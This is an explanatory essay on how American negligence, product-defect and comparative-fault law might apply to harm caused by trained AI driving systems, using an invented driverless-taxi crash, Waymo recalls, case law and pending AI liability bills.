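# Design-defect, negligence and comparative-fault law applied to learned AI behavior

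## Tort rules and how trained systems differ from programmed ones

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. When a machine causes the harm, the two most important branches are negligence, which covers careless conduct, and product liability, which covers defective goods. Judges developed both around human decisions, such as a driver looking away from the road or an engineer choosing a bolt that is too weak. An artificial intelligence (AI) system trained on data fits this pattern awkwardly because much of what it does is learned behavior, which comes from patterns acquired in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lawyers and scholars in the United States disagree about which existing rule should apply when learned behavior hurts someone, and much of the debate so far concerns automated vehicles.

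In this invented example, a driverless taxi with nobody in the driver's seat is travelling along a city street at dusk when a person steps into the road away from any crosswalk. The taxi's driving policy, the trained software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking, brakes too late, and the taxi hits the person. Medical bills, lost earnings and other losses total $1,000,000. The developer trained the policy and decided how to build and release it. A separate company, the operator, runs the taxi fleet.

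### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win a negligence case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done, that the breach caused the injury, and that the plaintiff suffered damage. The taxi's victim would have little trouble proving duty or damage, since companies that put vehicles on public roads owe care to the people around them and the loss is plain. Breach is harder to prove, because the victim has to identify something the developer or operator should have done but did not. To prove causation, the victim must then show that doing it would have prevented the collision.

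Courts and textbooks often explain breach with a formula from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty to guard against such harm depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

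B < P × L

The owner whose care Hand was judging was also seeking damages. The attendant had no excuse for his absence during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. A court can apply the same reasoning to a pedestrian who crosses mid-block. Under comparative fault, the court reduces the pedestrian's recovery by any share of fault it assigns to the pedestrian.

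To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a taxi has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash like this one over its working life, and a heat-sensing camera would prevent it. Then P × L is 1/1,000 × $1,000,000, or $1,000. Reasonable care therefore requires the camera if it costs $400 to fit and maintain, but not if it costs $1,500. If the camera prevented only half of such crashes, it would be worth $500 per taxi, so reasonable care would still require it at $400.

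Real cases rarely provide numbers this clear. Hand qualified the algebra with "possibly", and Justia's commentary on his opinion calls the formula somewhat misleading because people can evaluate each variable in many ways. A camera has a price, but the burden of changing what a trained policy does is harder to state because the change may create new dangers.

### The three kinds of product defect

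Product liability starts from the condition of the thing sold. Its modern outline comes from the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes "Restatements", summaries of the law that bind no court but carry weight with judges. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products dates from 1998, sorts defects into three categories, and according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, the case law has widely adopted them. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces the definitions:

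- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even though the maker took all possible care.
- A product is defective in design when a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version, would have reduced its foreseeable risks and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence makes it not reasonably safe.

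A cracked lens on one taxi would be a manufacturing defect. If the developer knew that its policy detected people poorly in dim light and never told the operator, the victim might allege a warning defect. A weakness in dim light shared by every taxi in the fleet is a design issue. In each case the victim has to prove causation and damage.

Courts call all of this strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness, but the term fits manufacturing defects much better than design defects. Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces this mismatch to the mid-twentieth century, when most product cases involved something like a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Strict liability suited those cases because the manufacturer could best test for flaws and could spread the losses through insurance or prices, while an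 injured customer had little hope of proving what had gone wrong on the assembly line. In 1965 the previous Restatement adopted a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Plaintiffs then began to bring more claims about products that had been made exactly as designed. A judge can identify a fractured bottle as defective by comparing it with the maker's own design. When the complaint is about the design itself, the judge needs an outside measure of how safe it should have been. Most courts settled on a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if the reduction in risk from changing it would have outweighed the added expense, lost usefulness and new dangers. This is close to Hand's comparison of burden and expected loss, applied to a product instead of a person's conduct, and Sharkey calls the test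 "negligence-inflected". The 1998 Restatement went further by requiring the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, but many courts have declined to adopt that requirement.

The label "strict liability" still misleads people who follow the subject closely. The policy writer Dean Ball opened Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* by correcting his earlier essay, which had treated liability for design defects as strict. One remaining difference from negligence is that the court judges the product, so the plaintiff need not reconstruct how carefully the developer's staff worked. This matters for software, where Ball notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims because the standard of care developers owe is hard to state.

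Trained systems push most disputes toward design. Son Tan Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observes that copies of software hardly vary, which makes manufacturing defects rare. Nguyen's example of one is an interrupted download that leaves a single copy incomplete. Flaws in training data or in the structure of a model affect the whole product line. (Whether software is a product at all is a separate dispute, and a livelier one for chatbots than for cars.)

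### How training produces behavior

In conventional software, engineers write the instructions that the machine follows. A driving policy gets most of its behavior from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers don't set the weights by hand. A training program does so by repeatedly feeding the network examples, scoring its output, and adjusting the weights to improve the score. The final weights and the network's structure determine how the car responds to, for example, a shape at the edge of a dark road.

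The developer influences the system's behavior through the data and the scoring rule, which engineers call the training objective. In imitation learning, the data are recordings of driving, and the score rises as the network's output comes closer to what the recorded driver did. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties according to what happens. Imitation-trained policies often have trouble when their own actions affect the situations they face next, which *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to a mismatch between the training objective and the real demands of driving. A developer therefore knows exactly what it rewarded but knows much less precisely what behavior the system learned.

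Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Alphabet's driverless-taxi company trains and updates its driving system. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that can run on a car in real time. It refines the driving policy with reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches driving records from cars on the road for poor behavior, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as new training data. The company tests the retrained policy in simulation and releases it to the fleet when its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage.

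Developers differ in how much they leave to training. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that the reasons for such a system's decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's cars have an additional layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison. The architecture still matters in court, because a plaintiff can find and criticize an explicit limit written by an engineer.

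### What changes when no one wrote the rule

Suppose first that the taxi's braking had depended on a written rule to brake when the estimated likelihood of a person ahead passed 60 percent, and that a programmer had typed 90 by mistake. An expert witness could find the line, learn from the version history who wrote it and when, correct it, and replay the scene to show that the taxi would have stopped. The correction would cost almost nothing, so the case is easy under both Hand's formula and the risk-utility test.

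A trained driving policy might brake in time for nearly everyone who crosses at dusk and too late for a few. The late braking comes from millions of weights acting together, and the same weights produce the timely braking. The policy has an error rate, but it contains no single mistake like a mistyped number in a programmed system. *Law Proofing the Future* (Gregory Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of an automated truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its network has classified stopped cars as background, an error Dickinson traces "only to the inscrutable weightings of a neural network". He also lists a delivery robot that fails to recognize a pedestrian in low light until too late. Dickinson thinks courts can adapt existing doctrines to such cases without replacing the law. People still chose how many dusk scenes went into the training data, how heavily to penalize a late stop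 and what test results were good enough for release. A plaintiff can attack any of these choices, but each is connected to the crash only through its effect on the odds.

Repairs to a trained system are also harder to contain. Fixing one part of an ordinary program can break another, but engineers can usually trace which parts depend on the line they changed. Retraining shifts many weights at once and can change behavior that nobody meant to touch. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapted the driving software openpilot, compared several ways of training a policy. One variant was trained longer on recorded driving and came closest in its family to reproducing the recorded paths. But in simulated driving, where the policy's own actions changed what came next, it added the most "at-fault zeros", the study's term for failures attributed to the policy. Further training raised scores most in turns,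 yet turns remained the weakest scenes, and the finished policy still hit crossing or oncoming traffic when turning left. These results come from simulation and from one family of policies, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is in commercial fleets.

The obvious repair for the taxi is to make its policy react sooner to faint shapes near the curb. But that change may also make the taxi brake hard for shadows when another car is close behind. Anyone who proposes the repair in court has to weigh these new risks against its benefits.

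Developers measure how well a policy drives by running it many times and counting outcomes such as collisions, because nobody can read its behavior off its weights. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares driving policies by collision rate and similar measures over 1,000 simulated scenes. Waymo (2026) estimates from its own fleet's record that, across 270 million driverless miles on public roads through June 2026, at least 841 people avoided crash injuries they would otherwise have suffered. A negligence or product claim, however, concerns one collision, and a policy with an excellent average can still handle one type of scene badly.

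In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo acknowledged that its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went out. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the changes. Waymo's claim and the district's count could both be true, since a rate can fall below the human one without reaching zero. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry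 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said it had completed the remedy.

The same episode raises a problem of timing, because under the Restatement a court judges a product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution". A taxi fleet, unlike a toaster, may drive differently after each software update. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the release of August 20, 2025 up to, but not including, the release of November 5. Waymo owns all the cars, so there was no sale to fix the date, and a court would have to decide which release counts as the product. For risks that emerge later, Sharkey points to the duty to warn after a sale, which arises when a seller knows or should know that a product poses a substantial risk. Sharkey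 also argues that a developer's responsibility for a model does not end with testing before release.

Updates also give the developer and the operator ways to reduce risk without retraining anything. Waymo reported another recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and revised the cars' maps while the permanent remedy was still in development, and every affected vehicle had these interim changes by April 20, 2026. The invented taxi's operator could likewise have kept its cars off badly lit streets at dusk. A court can estimate the fares lost by taking that precaution, even if nobody can explain why the policy braked late.

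### Who counts as the driver

A dispute over an automated system can still involve the human. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from the engineering body SAE, divides driving automation into six levels. The table combines SAE's terms with the plain-language explanations in *Driving Automation Definitions*.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human has to do |
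|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Assists with either steering or speed | Drive |
| 2 | Assists with both steering and speed | Drive, supervising constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Take over when prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Nothing for safety, though some trips may need a human to finish them |
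| 5 | Does all the driving, to any destination | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The level depends on which feature is running, so one car can move between levels during a trip. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that at Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Under SAE's scheme, a person who stops watching the road while using such a feature is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

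The hypothetical taxi runs at Level 4, so the victim can seek damages from the developer and the operator, who can argue that the victim crossed carelessly. If it had been a private car with driver assistance switched on, the operator would have been the human at the wheel, and a jury would have had to decide that person's share of the fault. Level 3 falls between these cases because the human may stop watching the road but must respond to a prompt. SAE's levels describe roles in an engineering design and do not settle legal responsibility. *Driving Automation Definitions* cautions that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law.

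### Three positions on liability

Design-defect law makes the developer pay if a change to the system would have reduced risk by more than the change cost. Sharkey would extend this part of product liability to AI, and *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2025) teaches it through problems about AI-related harm. A reasonable-driver standard makes the manufacturer pay if the taxi drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have. Enterprise liability makes the business pay for the injuries its taxis cause, even if nothing was defective and no one was careless.

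## The case for design-defect law: was there a reasonable alternative design?

The leading statement of American design-defect law is section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement. It requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that its absence made the product not reasonably safe. The taxi's victim must therefore describe an alternative design that the developer could have built and that would probably have stopped the taxi in time.

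Twerski and Henderson, the two law professors who drafted section 2(b), later wrote in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that it expresses Hand's negligence formula in plain words, with the alternative design taking the place of the precaution. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule because many courts were deeply committed to the language of strict liability. In a footnote, they add that they did not want to be remembered for trying to kill strict products liability.

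Section 2(b) also limits the comparison to safer versions of the same kind of product. A court applying it does not decide whether driverless taxis in general do more harm than good, so a victim cannot win by arguing that nobody should sell them. According to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never held a manufacturer liable on that ground.

### Consumer expectations and California's two tests

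The older consumer-expectations test does not require an alternative design. Its drafters were thinking of products that fail to perform their intended function, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and jurors can recognize such failures without an engineer's help. Twerski and Henderson object to using the test for products that work as designed. They argue that jurors would decide from their own experience instead of the parties' evidence, which they liken to deciding by "the jury's whim". Masterman and Viscusi also find the test impossible to apply predictably, especially to complex products. They are nearly as critical of the risk-utility test, because they think courts struggle to apply its several factors consistently.

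Nearly everyone has expectations about how a driver should behave toward a pedestrian, though few people have any about how a neural network detects a person at dusk. Walker Smith (2017), a law professor, thinks a consumer is likely to expect an automated system to do at least as well as she would herself in any given situation.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Barker was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load began to shift. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had features such as stabilizing legs and a roll bar. The court held that he could win by showing that the loader was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. He could also win by showing that its design had caused his injury, unless the manufacturer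 then proved that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors can rely on everyday experience. A taxi that drove through a red light in clear weather might be such a case. Braking a second late for a faint shape at dusk would more likely call for the risk-benefit test, with expert witnesses on each side. *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof would then help the victim considerably, because the developer holds the training data, the weights and the simulator.

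Scholars disagree about how many states require an alternative design. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted the requirement. Twerski and Henderson wrote that in the "overwhelming majority" of American jurisdictions a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of an alternative design. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count formal rules or practice. A state's highest court may decline to make an alternative design a formal element of the claim while its trial judges still dismiss cases that lack one. Twerski and Henderson were looking at practice. They were also defending a rule they had written, and their survey is now 17 years old. Even so, a plaintiff's lawyer would be unwise to go to trial in most states without an alternative design.

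### Why scholars would apply these tests to AI

Walker Smith expects product liability to matter more as vehicles take over decisions that drivers used to make. He thinks plaintiffs will argue that an automated system performed unreasonably if a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. Both comparisons fit existing law. Comparing the system with a human driver matches the consumer-expectations test, and it can also be part of the risk-utility test if the plaintiff's alternative design is a car with a human driver and automatic safety features. Comparing it with another automated system is an ordinary dispute about alternative designs.

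His example of a rural intersection shows how demanding the second comparison could become. A careless driver runs a stop sign and hits another car. If a careful human is driving the other car, that person probably owes nothing. If the other car is driving itself, its injured passengers may argue that the software should have noticed that the first car wasn't slowing down and taken evasive action. A jury might expect such expert defensive driving from a machine but not from a person. Design-defect law can therefore require more than human care if a better design was feasible.

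Sharkey argues for product liability partly because it produces information. Drug trials cannot reveal everything a medicine will do in a larger and more varied population, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking. She expects liability to give AI developers the same incentive, and she thinks regulators could use the resulting information to write safety standards. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale, and a court can start from that record. Vehicle makers in the United States certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so a court judging the taxi would have no comparable record.

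She also wants courts to place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. In *Brookes v. Lyft Inc.*, one of her examples, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app was dangerous because its queries took the driver's eyes off the road. The Florida court allowed product-liability claims over the app, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk. In the taxi case, the same reasoning would favor holding the developer liable for the braking policy, though the operator may be able to avoid some crashes more cheaply by changing where the cars run.

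NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, a 2017 account of Mark Geistfeld's article on autonomous vehicles, explains that what each car learns is shared with the whole fleet. A court can therefore evaluate the fleet's driving as a single design, and Geistfeld thinks a manufacturer may avoid liability if that design is at least twice as safe as conventional driving. He found the law much more settled than other commentators did. The 2025 edition of his casebook has more than 50 review problems on harms related to AI.

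In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Geistfeld identifies a danger in the 1998 Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from the design the manufacturer intended. An airbag is meant to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so one that responds to those triggers as designed has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers, by contrast, usually state safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". If a court treats the goal as the intended design, every crash is a malfunction, and the developer is liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adding safety measures. He would revive the consumer-expectations test in what he believes was its original form. An AI system would be defective if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate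 warning about the remaining risks.

The argument depends on treating the developer's goal as the design. A court could instead treat the released weights as the design, in which case every taxi would match its design and the dispute would return to section 2(b). Geistfeld's remedy also suits passengers better than pedestrians, because a passenger can read a warning and take the bus, while the person crossing the road at dusk received no warning and did not choose the taxi.

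### What counts as the design of a trained system

Engineers make some design choices outside the model, such as where the car may drive and what sensors it carries. They make others in the model itself, through the training data, the training objective and any retraining. The table gives an example of an alternative design a plaintiff might propose for each.

| Design choice | Part of the system | Possible alternative |
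|---|---|---|
| Where and when the system may run | Around the model | No service on badly lit streets after sunset |
| Sensors | Around the model | A heat-sensing camera |
| Filters on the model's output | Around the model | A fixed rule that slows the car when detection is uncertain |
| Driver monitoring, in a car with driver assistance | Around the model | A camera that detects when the driver stops watching the road |
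| Training data | In the model | More scenes of people crossing at dusk |
| Training objective | In the model | A heavier penalty for stopping late |
| Retraining | In the model | Another round of training aimed at missed pedestrians |

An alternative design that changes only the parts around the model is easy for a plaintiff to describe. An expert can price a heat-sensing camera, point to any competitor that uses one, and test whether it would have detected the victim. Keeping the car off dark streets needs no new technology. Developers change such limits themselves, as Waymo did when it tightened its weather restrictions because of flooded roads. Plaintiffs in other fields have also focused on features like these. Sharkey reports that the defects alleged in federal litigation against social media companies included endless feeds and a lack of screen-time limits, as well as the design of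 the algorithms. People suing Tesla over Autopilot have likewise argued for stricter driver monitoring and limits on where the feature works.

Alternatives in the model are harder to specify. If a plaintiff proposes training the taxi's policy on more dusk scenes, nobody knows exactly what the new policy will do until someone has trained and tested it. The Restatement's commentary does not require the plaintiff to build a prototype, so an expert may testify that a safer design was feasible. For a bridge or a ladder, the expert can support that opinion with established calculations. But an expert who has not retrained the taxi's policy can only predict how millions of weights would have changed, and will usually need the developer's data and simulator to do better.

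Walker Smith notes that an alternative design may cost almost nothing if it changes only a few lines of code. That could mislead a jury about a trained model. Raising the penalty for a late stop may take one line, but the developer must then retrain the model and repeat the safety tests before using the change. He also expects plaintiffs to attack how a system weighs the risk of a crash against the risk of a delay. A jury may readily agree that the developer should have given safety more weight, and outrage at the numbers could lead some juries to award punitive damages. But when a system makes decisions based on probabilities, the plaintiff may struggle to connect those numbers to a particular crash.

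Walker Smith illustrates the problem with a minor collision in February 2016. One of Google's research cars was merging back into a lane and predicted that an approaching bus would yield. The test driver expected the same and did not intervene, but the bus kept coming. Google then updated its software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. Walker Smith observes that the new version was less likely to attempt a similar maneuver but might still do so. An engineer proposing the update as an alternative design could say that it made such a collision less likely, but would need more evidence to say that it would have prevented this one.

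The developer's records may be the plaintiff's best source of alternative designs for the model. Developers often train several candidate policies before choosing one for release. If an unreleased candidate performed better at dusk and about as well in other conditions, the plaintiff has a finished alternative with test results. The developer would then have to explain why it didn't release that candidate.

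### Calculating whether the taxi's design was defective

Suppose the taxi fleet injures four people a year by failing to detect pedestrians at dusk, at a cost of $1 million per injury. Retraining the policy would cost $1.5 million a year and prevent three of these injuries, saving $3 million. But the retrained policy would also brake more often for shadows, and some of the cars behind would run into the taxis. Retraining has a net benefit only if these rear-end crashes cost less than $1.5 million a year. The table also includes keeping the taxis off badly lit streets, with an invented figure for lost fares.

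| Alternative design | Direct cost per year | Cost of new crashes | Total burden | Injury costs prevented | Is the old design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with few rear-end crashes | $1.5m | $0.2m | $1.7m | $3m | Yes |
| Retraining, with many rear-end crashes | $1.5m | $1.6m | $3.1m | $3m | No |
| No service on badly lit streets | $2.5m | None | $2.5m | $4m | Yes |

The old design is defective as long as retraining causes less than $1.5 million a year in new crashes. Above that figure, the victim needs a different alternative, and the ban on dark streets would qualify. The developer could reply that the ban would move some passengers into human-driven cars, and the court would have to decide whether crashes in those cars count against it. Because one passing alternative is enough, a plaintiff has good reason to start with design choices outside the model, such as the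 ban.

Besides proving that the design was defective, a victim must prove that the defect caused their injury. Since retraining would prevent three of the four injuries, each victim can argue that it would probably have prevented theirs. Suppose instead that a cheaper round of retraining costs $400,000 and prevents only one injury in four. The old design is still defective, because $400,000 is less than $1 million. But each victim has only a one-in-four chance of being the person it would have saved, so none can show causation from the averages alone. A victim would have to replay the recorded crash with the retrained policy and see whether the taxi stopped.

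### Hindsight, side effects and juries

After the crash, everyone knows the policy should have handled dusk better, but before release dusk was one of thousands of conditions that needed the developer's attention. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, warns that once plaintiffs in AI cases have told a jury "They didn't have to design it this way", jurors "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement".

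Section 2(b) limits this danger by counting only foreseeable risks and by judging the design as of the time of sale. If the developer's test records also show that the policy was missing people at dusk before release, the jury does not need hindsight to see the risk. But a fair calculation would also include the cost of finding the weakness, because searching for a thousand rare failures could be very expensive even if each would be cheap to repair once found. The objection is stronger in California, because the *Barker* court expressly allowed the jury to use hindsight in applying the risk-benefit test.

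Many engineers would worry more about side effects, since retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change. According to the Restatement's commentary, an alternative design is not good enough if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. This is why the calculation includes the rear-end crashes in the table. Side effects are hard to measure, however, because simulation reveals only those that someone has thought to test for. If the experts leave the jury unable to decide whether the new crashes would cost more or less than $1.5 million, the party with the burden of proof loses. The victim has that burden under section 2(b), and the developer has it under *Barker*'s risk-benefit test. For trained systems, who has the burden may decide more cases than any difference in the wording of the tests.

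The remaining objection is that jurors with no engineering training should not redesign software. Henderson raised this kind of concern in a 1973 article on "the limits of adjudication" in disputes over manufacturers' design choices, long before he helped write section 2(b). A design involves many connected decisions, and a jury sees only the one that went wrong. In *Dawson v. Chrysler Corp.* (1980), a police officer's car slid off a wet road and wrapped around a steel pole. The jury agreed with him that the car should have had a more rigid frame, although Chrysler argued that a rigid frame would be more dangerous in most other collisions. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict but was troubled that another jury could hold Chrysler liable for making a car too rigid. Similarly, one jury could fault the developer because the taxi braked too late, and another because it braked too hard.

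Section 2(b) narrows the jury's task to comparing the actual taxi with an alternative that an expert has described, and a judge can dismiss the case if the expert's evidence is too weak. Verdicts can still conflict, but courts have dealt with this problem in car design cases for decades. A developer can also prepare for such cases by recording which alternatives it tested and why it rejected them. A stronger complaint is that these cases are expensive to bring. Walker Smith points out that the need for expert witnesses discourages people with smaller injuries from suing at all. In his data on jury verdicts, defendants won 53 percent of motor-vehicle product cases and 35 percent of ordinary motor-vehicle negligence cases. The two groups involve different kinds of crashes, so the gap does not measure the effect of the legal rule alone.

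### Does a later update prove that an alternative existed?

Suppose the developer retrains the policy a month after the crash, and the new version stops for people at dusk. The update shows only that the developer could build a safer policy by the time it was released. The victim's lawyer would likely present it as the reasonable alternative design, but it may have depended on data from the crash itself, as Google's update did after the collision with the bus.

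Lawyers discuss this as a question of the "state of the art", roughly the best knowledge and technology reasonably available when the manufacturer sold the product. Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. A small minority judge the design by what people know at trial, and there the update would count for much more. Elsewhere, the update's value as evidence depends on how the developer made it. A quick round of retraining on old recordings suggests that the developer could have done the same before the crash, while reliance on a newly invented training method suggests that it could not.

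A judge may exclude evidence of even a convincing update. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a design defect. Without this rule, companies might avoid making their products safer for fear of creating evidence against themselves. A judge may still admit the repair for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. A developer can therefore often keep the update out of evidence by conceding that retraining was possible and arguing only about its cost and side effects.

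By contrast, the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer would be unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved, and invite more lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from using the improvement as evidence.

Frequent updates also create cases that fall outside the federal rule. Suppose a taxi hits one person in March, the developer sends a retrained policy to half the fleet in April, and a taxi still running the old policy hits a second person in May. The new policy is a later repair in the March victim's case, but in the May victim's case it is an alternative design that was already on the road before the crash. A developer that takes the sensible step of releasing updates in stages to catch side effects will regularly be in this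 position.

### Proposals to write the rule down for AI

A bill before Congress would apply this law directly to AI. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to bring product-liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill's text, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), repeats section 2(b) almost word for word, including the requirement of a reasonable alternative design.

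Under the bill, a claimant doesn't have to show an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". This exception also comes from the Restatement, whose commentary gives the example of an exploding novelty cigar. In some circumstances, a court could infer a defect from the incident itself. A system that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, but compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favor.

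The bill leaves unclear whether a strict-liability claim requires an alternative design. It lists a claim for careless design separately from a claim for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", and makes developers strictly liable for the latter even if they took all possible care. But the paragraph that requires an alternative design refers only to the claim for careless design. A claimant could argue that the strict-liability claim needs no alternative, and a developer would answer that the requirement covers every allegation of defective design. If the claimant's reading prevailed, the requirement would lose much of its practical effect.

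Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk lists Peter Welch, a Democrat who joined in March 2026, and Angus King, an independent, as additional cosponsors. Members of Congress have since proposed other measures. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would override state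 AI laws. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

The American Law Institute's council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, with Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale as reporters. Participants include Sharkey, Walker Smith and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute chose to write "principles" instead of a Restatement because courts had not yet decided enough AI cases to restate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers bodily injury and property damage, which would include the taxi crash, but not harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) reports that the project was still in development as of May 2026, but that preliminary drafts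 were already influencing legal and academic discussion.

The finished principles may not rest mainly on product law. Geistfeld's recent work would restore a form of strict product liability. But according to the ALI Adviser's summary, an article Ramakrishnan published in June 2026 gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for tort claims over foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other AI systems on.

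## The case for a reasonable-driver standard

A victim who sued the taxi's developer for negligence could claim that its engineers trained or tested the driving policy carelessly. Proving that would take much the same evidence as a design-defect claim. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor Widen and vehicle-safety researcher Koopman propose that courts judge how the taxi drove instead. The manufacturer would then be liable for harm caused by the taxi's careless driving, even if its engineers did nothing wrong.

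### The computer driver

When a human driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver. A driverless taxi has no human driver to sue, and its computer is not a legal person that can owe anyone a duty of care. Widen and Koopman want legislatures to close this gap by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines it as a computer that controls a vehicle's steering and other motion on public roads, whether or not a human is monitoring it as a backup. This legal fiction would let a court find that the computer drove negligently, even though the computer has no assets to pay damages.

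*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) offers draft statutory language for the standard of care, under which a computer driver would be negligent whenever a court or jury found that it had failed to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones, so a computer driver that only matched it would often be negligent.

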